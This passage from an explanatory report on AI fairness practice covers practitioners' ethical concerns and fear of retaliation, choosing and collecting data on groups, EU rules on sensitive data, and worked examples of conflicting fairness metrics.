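The fear of retaliation had some basis. When an engineer in the aid sector raised a concern, a director replied that he couldn't fire a contractor but that the sector was small and the engineer's career in it was more or less over. The insurance programmer, who left several jobs over ethics, was once so distressed that he vomited in the car park before work. Stories of retaliation also reach people who have never experienced it. A participant in the study by Widder and Nafus brought up Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper.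 She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The participant wrongly thought she had been something like a vice-president of ethics, but concluded from her case that Google cares about ethics only until it affects the business.

Even employees with ethics in their job title take a risk when they act on a concern. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews with ethics workers at technology companies and observations of industry workshops, describes a gap between what companies say publicly and what they do, and reports that individual employees bear the risks of trying to close it.

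People who have concerns but stay in their jobs may outnumber those who leave. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, carried out for researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. They all still worked there, and a study that attracts people with a dramatic story will tend to miss them.

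### Awareness without the means to act

The newest interviews suggest that many concerns never reach a manager. In *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu and Collins (2026) used grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from the interviews instead of testing an existing one. They summarise the result as "ethical awareness without ethical agency", meaning that engineers know and care about the risks but can't act on their concerns. One participant thought that all the concerns were valid but that nobody raised them.

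They name five mechanisms:

- Responsibility fragmentation: the further an engineer works from the end user, the less responsible the engineer feels, as in the translation chain.
- Compliance displacement: tools and checkboxes take over from ethical judgement.
- Incentive misalignment: leaders reward speed over rigour.
- Financial displacement: commercial pressure gradually wears down people's motivation to act ethically.
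- Institutional skill mismatch: companies expect engineers to make ethical judgements without having trained them to do so.

According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the interviewees came from technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. Vlasceanu and Collins found the central pattern in all four fields. It is hard to know how much weight this carries, because neither the paper's abstract nor the university's announcement gives the number of interviewees. The researchers also built their theory from these interviews, so it fits them by design, and they plan a larger survey to see whether it holds elsewhere.

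Two of the mechanisms are a little hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Vlasceanu and Collins say that more ethics training won't solve the problem, yet one of their five mechanisms is a lack of training. Both claims can be true if training is needed but useless on its own, since an engineer who has learned to recognise an unfair outcome still needs someone to approve the time to fix it. Financial displacement is harder to reconcile. If commercial pressure reduces people's motivation, then some engineers care less than they used to, and giving them more authority wouldn't by itself restore their motivation.

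We also can't tell from the interviews whether speaking up would have failed, because people who keep quiet when they expect to lose never find out how their manager would have responded. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, says the people she interviewed described workplaces where raising concerns harms your career. The insurance programmer's story supports them, but the crane and hospital cases ended much better than a pessimist would have predicted.

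In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, published in October 2026, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans studied how people make sense of AI in general. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society was one of four things that people found hard, along with keeping up with new information, communicating across groups and weighing competing priorities.

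The researchers didn't recruit people for having ethical concerns, so confusion about responsibility isn't limited to those who volunteer for ethics studies. They also found that people disagree about what an AI system is, with views ranging from an ordinary tool to something like a humanlike mind. This probably affects whom they blame. Someone who sees a chatbot as a colleague may blame it for harm that someone who sees it as a tool would have to trace to a person. But the latest of these interviews are from 2023, so they don't show how developers assign responsibility now that AI systems carry out long tasks on their own.

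### Too little power, or an excuse

One reading of all this is that practitioners lack power. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a 2026 paper about civilian AI research that ends up in military and surveillance systems, argues that researchers often have no institutional means of influencing how others use their work, and that efforts to raise their awareness overlook this. The other reading is that spreading responsibility around gives people an excuse. *Excuses, excuses* argues that the market treats AI developers as marginal moral agents and lets them not think about their own responsibilities, and that this is morally unjustifiable.

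The best way to tell the two apart is to look at what people did with the power they had. The insurance programmer proposed a cheap fix, pressed the client to accept it and quit his job when that failed, so it would be unfair to call his powerlessness an excuse. The translation engineer could have tested some sentences, or left a note warning the next engineer that nobody had. Either might have taken an afternoon, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone would have stopped him. He seems to have sincerely believed that bias was someone else's job, but that belief may also have been convenient for him.

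People can also have partial control over how their work is used. The team that removed part of its face-detection software couldn't prevent misuse, but it made misuse harder. Nearly everyone in a supply chain can truthfully say "I can't control what people do with it," so that doesn't excuse them from responsibility for what they can control.

The lack-of-power reading is therefore strongest for concerns about a whole product or business, where an engineer can do little except leave. It is weaker for small matters within someone's own work, which is how many fairness issues start. To a manager, a report that a captioner calls female doctors nurses looks much more like the crane error than like an objection to payday lending, so the practitioner who raises it has a better chance of getting it addressed than most of the people in the 2023 study. That chance falls if the fix needs new data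 or a later release date, because someone else then has to approve the expense or delay.

How often each reading is true is unknown, because the people in these studies described their own conduct and no one checked with their managers. It would help to study workplaces where people can refuse work without penalty. One respondent to the survey by Widder and colleagues worked at a company where nobody had to take part in military projects. If many people with doubts used such a policy, that would suggest that their colleagues elsewhere had been holding back out of fear for their jobs, while if hardly any did, lack of power would be a less convincing explanation.

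## Deciding which groups to check and getting data about them

Practitioners have to notice a fairness issue before they can raise it with a manager, and they can only see differences between groups they compare. A team has to choose those groups, gather enough examples from each, and know which group each person in the data belongs to.

### Why the usual list of groups can miss the problem

The technical director who doubted their right to define society's future also told Holstein and colleagues that people usually think first of attributes such as ethnicity and gender. The director thought the choice of groups should depend on the product and the problem instead. For software that scores essays, it might be more important to compare native and non-native speakers of the language.

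Suppose the software scores 1,000 essays, 100 of them by non-native speakers. It gives an unfairly low mark to 30% of the non-native speakers and 5% of the native speakers. If non-native speakers are equally common among boys and girls, a team that compares only the two sexes will find an error rate of 7.5% for both and miss the gap between native and non-native speakers.

Now suppose that 200 of the students are Asian, and 50 of them are non-native speakers. A comparison by ethnicity will show errors for about 11% of the Asian students and 7% of the others. The team will learn that something is wrong, but they will see a gap of 5 points when the real gap, between native and non-native speakers, is 25. Collecting more essays by Asian students, the obvious remedy, would mostly add essays by native speakers, which the software already scores well.

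The usual list of groups to check comes partly from the law. When Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) asked practitioners about demographic data for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, the practitioners generally pointed to the categories that the law treats as protected or sensitive. These categories are a sensible place to start because many of them reflect a history of discrimination, but lawmakers didn't choose them with uses like essay scoring in mind.

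About half of the 2019 survey's respondents wanted help identifying relevant groups, and the task has become harder since. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners who work with generative AI struggle to define a fair output, partly because the possible outputs vary so much and partly because it is unclear whom they affect. The developers of an essay scorer, by contrast, know that it will score students.

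### What a team can't see from the inside

Several teams in the 2019 study held meetings to imagine everything that could go wrong with their product. A few also asked job candidates about fairness, hoping to hire people who were good at spotting bias. Both methods depend on what the team members happen to know.

One developer worked on image-captioning software that customers used around the world. Many of them complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. The developer had trouble adding more pictures of under-represented celebrities from Taiwan because they didn't know what those celebrities looked like, and so couldn't pick out the right pictures or check them. They could easily have done this for Beyoncé, whose face they knew.

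The team's blind spot therefore hindered the fix even after customers had pointed out the problem. Hiring someone from Taiwan would have helped in this case, but no team can include someone from every country where people use its product. Holstein and colleagues suggest that teams could share test sets and case studies, or bring in outsiders for particular tasks. Of the respondents who saw the question, 67% said that tools for pooling knowledge across teams would be very or extremely useful.

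Without such knowledge, teams tend to learn about problems from the public. In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious issues only after release, despite running user studies. The software engineer who asked about unknown unfairness said a team finds out when "someone raises hell online". This works only if the people affected can notice the error and draw attention to it. A blind user who relies on a caption may have no way of knowing it is wrong.

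Teams now seem to start thinking about fairness earlier. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2024 and 2025 describe many teams considering sensitive attributes and possible effects on marginalised groups while still framing the problem. This gives a team more time to act, but the team can still choose the wrong groups to check.

### Asking the people a system affects

A team can also ask people outside the company what might go wrong. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and found that 22 recommended this as a way to anticipate risks. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Respondents answered most questions about one system they had worked on, which made it harder for them to describe good intentions instead of what had happened.

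Most respondents (58%) had involved typical end users. Far fewer had involved people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as job applicants ranked by a recruiter's software.

| Group | Respondents who said their system affects it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who are not users | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

At most about a third of the 32% who knew of affected non-users had asked them anything. For the general public, the equivalent figure is at most one in seven.

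Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. They found no significant difference. But only about 14 respondents had involved affected non-users and about five had involved the public, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Involvement also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), both of which require at least a prototype. None of the ten interviewees had decided a system's purpose with its intended users or the other people it would affect. A student who tests a nearly finished essay scorer can report a confusing screen, but the team has already chosen the essays used to train it. Deng and colleagues similarly found in the wider literature that companies have involved users more since 2023, but mostly through user researchers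 and after settling the core features.

The reasons for involving people help explain who gets asked. In the survey, 58% of respondents wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, while 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders might conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, but management responded only to the prospect of bad press.

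These figures come from 130 respondents, 99 of whom Kallina and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The site had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied largely on people's own accounts of their experience.

### Farsight, a tool for foreseeing harms

Software can also help a team think of people it has overlooked. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who build applications by writing prompts, the instructions given to a large language model. In early design sessions with ten Google employees, three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they typically considered harms when writing prompts, but none of the six without that expertise did.

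Farsight works inside the program where someone writes the prompt:

1. It converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures. A symbol beside the prompt becomes more prominent if some of the reports are similar.
2. Clicking on the symbol opens a sidebar with the headlines of those reports. It also lists ways in which people might use or misuse the application, each with a possible harm. A language model writes this list.
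3. Another click opens a tree diagram. The model suggests uses for the application, then people whom each use would affect, and then harms to those people. The user can edit, add or delete anything.

The tree is the most relevant part for choosing groups, because it has users consider who might be affected before they consider how.

To test the tool, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 Google employees who had experience writing prompts. Each first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then spent up to 25 minutes listing harms from software that detects toxic text. For this task, 14 of them used Farsight, another 14 used a lighter version without the tree, and the rest used a document of existing guidance. Finally, they had ten minutes to list harms from an article summariser, again without help.

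| Aid in the middle task | Average change in the number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight without the tree | +3.00 |
| Guidance document | −0.14 |

After using either version of Farsight, participants listed more harms on their own. The tree did not increase the number further, but it had the strongest effect on whether participants thought about people an application affects indirectly.

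It is less clear whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid had produced them. The average scores did not change significantly, but the raters hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With scores that noisy, the study could have missed a change in quality.

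The lists also covered every kind of harm, from cheating at school to lost income, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean that someone has become better at spotting unfairness between groups. Some participants who had used the guidance document said they had started to think more about under-represented social groups, even though it didn't increase the number of harms they listed. For fairness work, that shift may be more useful than two or three extra harms.

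Participants disagreed about whether to count harm to people who don't use an application, such as students who fall behind because they lack the maths tutor that others use. Kallina and colleagues found that teams seldom consult such people. A language model can suggest them, but it can also leave people out, and a user who trusts the tree may stop looking for others. Participants did all the tasks in a single session, so it isn't known whether the improvement lasts.

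### Collecting the data

Once a team has chosen its groups, it needs examples from each. Academic research before 2019 mostly treated the data as fixed and tried to correct the model, but many of the practitioners Holstein and colleagues interviewed saw the training data as the most important place to intervene. Only 21% of survey respondents were on teams that had tried to fix a fairness issue. Collecting more training data was the most common strategy among them, used by 73%, or about 41 people.

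Few teams had a process for collecting balanced data. One software engineer compared their team's approach to the Wild West, and a data scientist said their team took in whatever data was available.

| Type of help | Share who saw the question | Share of those who called it at least "very" useful | Share of all 267 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on what to collect, during collection | 25% | 60% | about 15% |
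| Tools to link data collectors and model developers | 79% | 52% | about 41% |
| Tools for designing test sets | 70% | 66% | about 46% |
| Tools for pooling knowledge across teams | 71% | 67% | about 48% |
| Audits that work without individual demographic data | 69% | 70% | about 48% |
| Tools to reduce human bias in labelling or scoring | 79% | 69% | about 55% |

The 60% for guidance during collection comes from only about 67 people, so it is less certain than the figures below it.

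An engineer on an essay-scoring product explained why such guidance would help. To score African American students fairly, the model needed examples of their high-scoring essays, but these were very rare in the team's data. The team paid people to score essays by hand, so it couldn't afford to score everything in the hope of finding more. For example, if one essay in 50 was the kind it needed, the team would have to score about 10,000 to find 200. At schools where one in ten was, it would have to score only about 2,000. The engineer wanted to know which schools to approach and which essays were worth paying to score.

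The same engineer wanted better communication between the people who decide what data to collect and the people who build models. If the collectors don't record whether a student is a native speaker, the modellers can't compare native and non-native speakers, no matter how many essays they have.

Some teams improve a product with data from its users, so people who rarely use it contribute little data. If the product works badly for them, they have even less reason to use it. A technical manager in speech recognition wanted to know how to encourage particular groups to use a product more, for example with games designed for those groups.

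More data can also bring in more human bias. The essay-scoring team suspected that irrelevant things were influencing its paid scorers. The engineer imagined a tool that could rewrite an essay in the style of another group without changing its content. The team would slip the rewritten essays in among the real ones, and if the rewritten versions got different scores from the originals, the scorers were reacting to style. Language models can now do the rewriting, but someone would still have to check that the content stayed the same.

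Practitioners still lack most of the help they want with data. Deng and colleagues report that most responsible AI tools still focus on a model's outputs, and that practitioners lack support for labelling data fairly and exploring it before training.

### How many people a comparison needs

How many examples of each group a test set needs depends on how small a difference the team wants to be able to see. If a model makes errors for a share p of the n people tested, the usual 95% margin of error is about:

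1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the error rate measured on 50 people is 10%, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. With 1,000 people, the margin is about 2 points, which narrows the range to 8% to 12%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

When a team compares two groups, the precision of the result depends largely on the size of the smaller one. Suppose a test set has 950 essays by native speakers and 50 by non-native speakers, and the model gets 10% of each wrong. The margin of error on the difference between the two error rates is 8.5 percentage points. Adding another 950 native speakers' essays would reduce it only to 8.4, while adding 50 by non-native speakers would reduce it to 6.2. A team that enlarges its test set at random will spend most of its money on the group it can already measure precisely.

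The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. A team learns less from 50 essays written in one classroom than from 50 written at different schools, because classmates have had the same teacher and perhaps the same assignment.

User studies can be too small to reveal failures that affect particular groups. A researcher who worked on chatbots told Holstein and colleagues that the team could recruit only eight or ten participants at a time, and that even a deliberately diverse group of that size couldn't represent everybody. If a chatbot fails 10% of the time for some group, and two participants from that group each try it once, there is an 81% chance that neither will see a failure.

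### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Most methods for measuring fairness need the sensitive attribute for each individual, so even a large test set doesn't help if nobody has recorded it. Many teams have this data only for whole schools or regions, or not at all. In the United States, for instance, privacy law and school policies typically prevent companies from collecting such data about individual pupils.

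A few teams in the 2019 study had tried to work with coarser data but soon gave up because they lacked the time to develop a method. One interviewee pointed out that coarse data can also mislead. A company may know the demographics of a whole school, but if only the gifted or remedial students use its product, their demographics may be quite different from the school's.

Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, most of them in technology companies and in the United States, to find out why demographic data was missing. Almost all said that lack of access to it was a significant barrier. Nearly every company that gathered its own data had gender and age, and often used them to look for bias. Few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had data on race, so most didn't check for racial bias. A practitioner in social media said that people asked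 "Where's race?" whenever the team did an assessment.

Privacy law was one reason the companies had data on gender and age but not on race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include race but not gender or age. Few participants thought the regulation ruled out collecting such data altogether, but many said their organisation avoided the risk. Legal and privacy teams also asked whether new data was necessary, and practitioners found it hard to prove that it was before they had done the analysis.

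Participants said that companies outside the most regulated industries also feared that finding discrimination without a clear plan for fixing it might expose them to a lawsuit, so not looking could seem safer. The law in finance was clearer but inconsistent. American lenders have to collect demographic data for mortgages but are almost barred from collecting it for other credit products.

Customers are often unwilling to share demographic data. When one social media company asked its users if they would like to provide more, the consensus was no, because people suspected the company would use it to decide what not to show them. Optional surveys by American financial companies had very low response rates. Collecting the data was easier in healthcare, because providers often need it for treatment.

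Even recorded answers can be misleading. On one platform, "unknown" gender covered both people who had never answered and people who had declined to say, so anyone comparing that category with men and women would be treating a mixture as a single group.

Andrus and colleagues regard it as an open question when a company should have this data at all. The gesture-recognition engineer had a similar doubt about targeting people. Deng and colleagues note that missing data also makes it harder to involve the people affected, because a company that can't record ethnicity has trouble inviting users from a particular ethnic group to a study.

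Researchers have proposed encryption schemes that would let a company use sensitive data only for audits. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees thought encryption wouldn't be enough, since somebody would still have to convince customers and policymakers that the scheme was secure. A couple of them preferred to have the people who already hold sensitive knowledge apply it themselves. Hospital staff, for example, could use what they know about their patients to make a system fairer without passing it on to the developer.

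### Guessing the missing attribute

Some teams try to guess the attribute from other data. A data scientist in automated hiring told Holstein and colleagues about the "SETHtimator", short for sex and ethnicity estimator. For one data set, the team had only people's names and their IP addresses, which give a rough location. It combined these with a database of names and trained a classifier to estimate someone's likely gender or ethnicity from their name and region. The tool was buggy and the team decided not to use it, but the data scientist would still have liked a reliable version.

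American financial companies and their consumer regulator use a more established method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It estimates a person's race by starting with the racial make-up of people who share their surname and adjusting for where they live. Suppose that 60% of people with a surname are Black and 40% are white, and that Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in a given neighbourhood. The odds change from 60:40 to 240:40, so someone with that surname who lives there has an 86% chance of being Black.

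Practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that at some companies, a separate compliance team tested each finished model for discrimination and sent it back if it found any. The engineers never saw the results. This makes it harder to design a model around the test, but leaves the engineers with little idea of how their model affects different groups.

Attitudes to guessing people's demographics varied widely. One participant in hiring, where employers often have the real data, couldn't see why anyone would do it. Others objected to companies guessing something as personal as race or sexual orientation without consent. But a guess is sometimes the better measure. If users of a platform treat each other differently according to the race they see in a photograph, perceived race matters more than the race a person would write on a form.

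Wrong guesses about who belongs to which group usually make a gap in error rates look smaller than it is. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the model is wrong for 20% of A and 10% of B, so the true gap is 10 points. The team has to guess each person's group and is right for 80% of each.

The team then labels 1,000 people as A, of whom 800 belong to A and 200 belong to B. If its wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors, 160 of the A members and 20 of the B members suffer an error, a rate of 18%. Among the people it labels B, the error rate is 12%, so the team sees a gap of 6 points. If it knew how accurate its guesses were, it could recover the true gap by dividing 6 by 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2), but to learn that accuracy it would need the true attribute for at least some people.

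The correction also fails if wrong guesses and model errors are connected.

| Where the model's errors fall | Error rate, labelled A | Error rate, labelled B | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the guesses | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| Half of each group's errors fall on people guessed wrongly | 15% | 15% | none |
| All of A's errors fall on people guessed correctly, B's are unrelated | 22% | 8% | 14 points |

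The second case could arise if some people have patchy records, which make them harder for the model to assess and for the team to classify. The third could arise if a hiring model gives lower scores to people with distinctive names, because those names also make their group easy to guess. A team that has only guesses about people's groups can't tell which case applies.

Guessed labels are also less reliable for small groups. If A makes up only 10% of the people and the guesses are still right 80% of the time, most of those labelled A belong to B. Even with unrelated errors, the apparent gap shrinks to less than 3 points.

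### What EU law now allows

As passed in 2024, the European Union's AI Act allowed the use of sensitive data to look for bias in high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and for marking students' work, but only in exceptional cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July and now in force, amends the Act. Under the new *Article 4a*, providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of personal data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

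The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, summarises the main conditions:

- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose.
- The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with state-of-the-art security.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The firm adds that the new article extends the permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that deploy them as well as those that develop them. An image captioner could therefore qualify as well as an essay scorer. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" test and limit the scope clearly.

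The conditions could still hinder a team. A developer who can test a product on computer-generated faces would have to explain why those aren't good enough. Deleting the data after a correction also makes later versions of the product harder to check, since the team may have to collect the data again.

The permission came before the duty to use it. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems in products covered by the sector-specific laws listed in Annex I will apply from 2 August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that data protection law still applies alongside the new article.

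The change weakens one of the reasons practitioners gave Andrus and colleagues for not having the data, at least in Europe. Companies may still fear what they will find, and the law doesn't make users more willing to state their ethnicity. The rules may also change again. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position for a separate bill that would loosen data protection and free up personal data for training AI. The bill is not yet law.

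## Measuring unfairness in a product

Once a team has groups to compare and some data about them, it has to decide what to measure. It could look at how often each group gets a good outcome, how often the model is right about each group, or how well the whole product works for each group. These measures can give conflicting results, even for the same model and the same people.

### One loan model, several answers

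Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loans, and 100 people from each of two groups apply. In group A, 60 people are qualified, meaning they would repay, and in group B, 40 are. The model approves 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the others in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and approved | 48 | 32 |
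| Not qualified but approved | 4 | 6 |
| All approved | 52 | 38 |

Two common fairness metrics start from the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the good outcome:

selection rate = applicants approved ÷ all applicants

The selection-rate difference is one group's rate minus the other's, here 52% − 38% = 14 percentage points. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 38 ÷ 52 = 0.73. If the bank approved both groups equally often, the difference would be 0 and the ratio would be 1.

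Equal opportunity leaves out the unqualified applicants and compares approval among the qualified:

approval rate among the qualified = qualified applicants approved ÷ all qualified applicants

This is 48 ÷ 60 for group A and 32 ÷ 40 for group B. Both rates are 80%, so equal opportunity holds even though the bank approves far fewer people from group B.

The gap in selection rates comes entirely from the different numbers of qualified people:

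(0.60 − 0.40) × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.14

The first bracket is the difference between the two groups' shares of qualified applicants. The second is the model's approval rate for qualified applicants minus its rate for unqualified ones. If each of those rates is the same for both groups, the groups' overall approval rates are equal only when the groups have the same share of qualified applicants or the model approves qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate.

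The bank could satisfy both metrics by approving unqualified applicants at a higher rate in group B than in group A. It would have to approve 20 of the 60 unqualified people in group B, or 33%, compared with 10% in group A. The 14 extra loans would all go to people who won't repay them, which could leave those people worse off than if the bank had rejected them.

Accuracy, which most teams already measure, doesn't help much. The model makes the right decision for 84 people in group A (48 approvals and 36 rejections) and 86 in group B (32 approvals and 54 rejections), so it is slightly more accurate for the group it approves less often. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) cites earlier research in which practitioners struggled to explain to others that accuracy can be the wrong measure of fairness.

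### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators treat a selection-rate ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign of discrimination. The loan model's ratio of 0.73 would fall below that threshold. The rule doesn't cover loans, but it appeals to a team because it gives them a number to aim for.

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) warn against using the rule to define unlawful discrimination. Disparate impact is the American legal doctrine on practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it, and a ratio can't establish whether the job does. Watkins and Chen also criticise researchers for building the rule into popular fairness toolkits.

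The ratio is also less precise than it looks. If the 200 applicants are a sample of the people the bank will deal with, the usual 95% range for the true ratio runs from about 0.53 to 1.00, so the bank can't be sure it is below 0.8. The equal opportunity measure is no more reliable, because it depends on only 60 qualified people in one group and 40 in the other, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups is 16 points.

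A real bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to that person, so it wouldn't know how many of the 48 people rejected in group A, or the 62 in group B, were qualified. It could calculate selection rates from its own records, but to measure equal opportunity it would have to estimate whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

Even with perfect data, the bank would still have to choose a metric. If fewer people in group B are qualified because employers have underpaid them for years, using equal opportunity means treating the effects of that underpayment as a fair starting point. Someone who thinks the bank should help undo those effects will care more about selection rates, while someone more worried about people taking on debts they can't repay will probably prefer equal opportunity.

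### Who says which metric to use

Practitioners ask for guidance on which form of fairness should take priority when two conflict. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), two legal scholars, found that most of the guidance documents lawmakers have released don't explain this. The same documents show little tolerance for fairness flaws of any kind, so a bank that follows one metric can expect trouble for falling short on another that conflicts with it.

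Company principles tend to be even less specific. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Fairness*, quote Microsoft's definition, "AI systems should treat all people fairly", which someone could use to defend either metric. They interviewed 22 AI practitioners about what "fair" meant and gave them no definition, partly because countries and companies each have their own.

Boufaied and colleagues also found that practitioners used inconsistent definitions and metrics of fairness. Only a few people, in mid-level and senior positions, defined fairness in ethical terms. Many teams either had no formal record of their product's fairness requirements or kept notes inconsistently on shared platforms. Two engineers could each judge whether the loan model was fair without noticing that they had measured different things.

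Some experts would rather let the public choose. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 specialists in fairness or recommender systems, 11 from industry and 10 from academia. Two of them suggested citizen panels, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts and then debate a policy. One imagined giving a panel half a day to choose between two or three metrics with significant trade-offs. This would partly address the concern of the technical director who doubted their right to define society's future, because people other than the developers would make the choice. But the company would still decide what to ask. Smith (2025), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, the doctoral thesis that includes this study, points out that such panels leave little room for people to object to the system's existence.

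### Products that don't approve or reject anyone

Very few practitioners could report any measurements of fairness in 2019. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, about 16 respondents could firmly say that their team had fairness metrics. About 14 could firmly say that their team ran automated tests for fairness (20% of those who saw the question, which was shown to 26% of respondents). Interviewees said their teams looked for security risks in advance but seldom for fairness issues. A technical manager in educational software said that developers had a checklist for a model's accuracy but nothing similar for fairness.

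Several teams had searched the research literature for metrics and found few that fitted their product. Most published metrics were for allocative harm and work by counting decisions, as in the loan example, but an image search doesn't involve approving or rejecting people. The fairness of its results also depends on what the user typed. A page of white men is a reasonable answer to "white male CEOs" but a questionable one to "CEO". Similarly, a chatbot reply that is harmless after one question can be insulting after another.

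Practitioners who worked on products with several models wanted to audit the whole system rather than each model in it. An educational software manager compared a lesson to a medical treatment. Developers test a treatment by measuring its effects on people, and they expect those effects to differ between groups.

Testing the whole product is useful because small gaps between groups can compound across its models. Suppose a product uses three models in a row, and a mistake by any one of them spoils the result. If each model is right 95% of the time for one group and 90% for another, and their mistakes are independent, the product works 86% of the time for the first group (0.95³) and 73% for the second (0.90³). A team that tested each model separately would find only 5-point gaps, which it might let pass, and miss the product's 13-point gap.

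One interviewee who worked on chatbots wanted to simulate large numbers of conversations and have software pick out the risky patterns. A data scientist on a mentoring product wanted simulated mentees. The product adapted to each person over a long period, so a small difference in early advice might grow, and a simulation could show this before it happened to anyone. But the team has to decide how simulated people behave, and if it doesn't know how some group uses the product, its simulation of that group will probably be wrong.

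Like the translation manager, many survey respondents wanted to find more examples of a problem after someone complained about it. Of the 70% who saw the question, 62% (about 43% of the whole sample) said a tool for this would be very or extremely useful. An image-captioning developer described the team's user testing as "more of a spot check" and wanted a full scan for bias. Other interviewees liked the idea but doubted that software could do it alone, because what counts as unfair depends heavily on context.

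### Planning a comparison with the whole team

A disaggregated evaluation measures a product's performance separately for each group instead of for everyone together. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, asked product teams to plan one, which shows where the difficulties arise better than asking people to remember them. They worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Seven of the teams completed both workshops, in which they had to:

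1. decide what good performance meant and how to measure it
2. choose the situations of use to consider
3. choose the people and groups most likely to get poor performance
4. work out what data they needed
5. decide how they would judge whether the results were fair.

The first step was easy for teams with a standard measure, such as the word error rate in speech recognition (roughly, the share of words the software gets wrong). Most teams didn't have one. A team that made text prediction software, which suggests the next words as someone types, normally counted how often users accepted a suggestion. A designer and product manager on the team objected that "usage is not a success metric". If the software suggests "he" after "The doctor said", plenty of people will accept it, which raises the score even though the suggestion repeats a stereotype. The team invented new measures of quality and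 of how bad the worst failures were. Several teams that had created new measures couldn't agree whether to use them for the fairness evaluation or keep the old ones.

A team working on fraud detection for money-transfer companies had a harder argument. The people responsible for catching fraud wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side didn't want it to label almost every client a fraudster. A team member said it came close to "a literal fight". The team got the two sides to meet and compromise on overall performance, but the people whose payments the model might wrongly flag weren't there. The team's technical manager thought the customer, meaning the money-transfer companies, should define the best metric.

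The choice of metric determines whose problems a team can find. An auditor wants to know what share of frauds the model catches, while an honest person sending money home wants to know what share of honest payments it flags. A team that measures only the share of frauds caught could find it equal across groups and miss that the model flags one group's honest payments three times as often as other groups'.

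The teams also listed more groups than they could test, so they had to rank them. They considered how severe the harm might be, but most had no way of asking the people affected and had to guess. They also considered how easily they could get data or fix a problem, how bad the publicity would be, and which markets mattered most to the business. One team mentioned British English because it could improve performance for those speakers quickly, though Madaio and colleagues thought British speakers were unlikely to be among the worst served. Ranking by publicity favours people who can make a complaint go viral, and ranking by the number of people affected favours large groups over small ones that may be harmed much more.

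Some teams considered testing their product on data from their own colleagues, because privacy rules made other data hard to get. An applied scientist pointed out that this would cover only people who type and talk like those building the system.

The same scientist wanted the company to list the groups that every team had to consider and let each team set its own priorities. Others wanted a central store of test data. Madaio and colleagues suspected that some participants asked for guidance partly because they wanted someone else to be responsible for ranking the groups. That seems likely, and it isn't necessarily a bad reason, because a team that ranks groups by itself under pressure to release has a strong incentive to start with the British.

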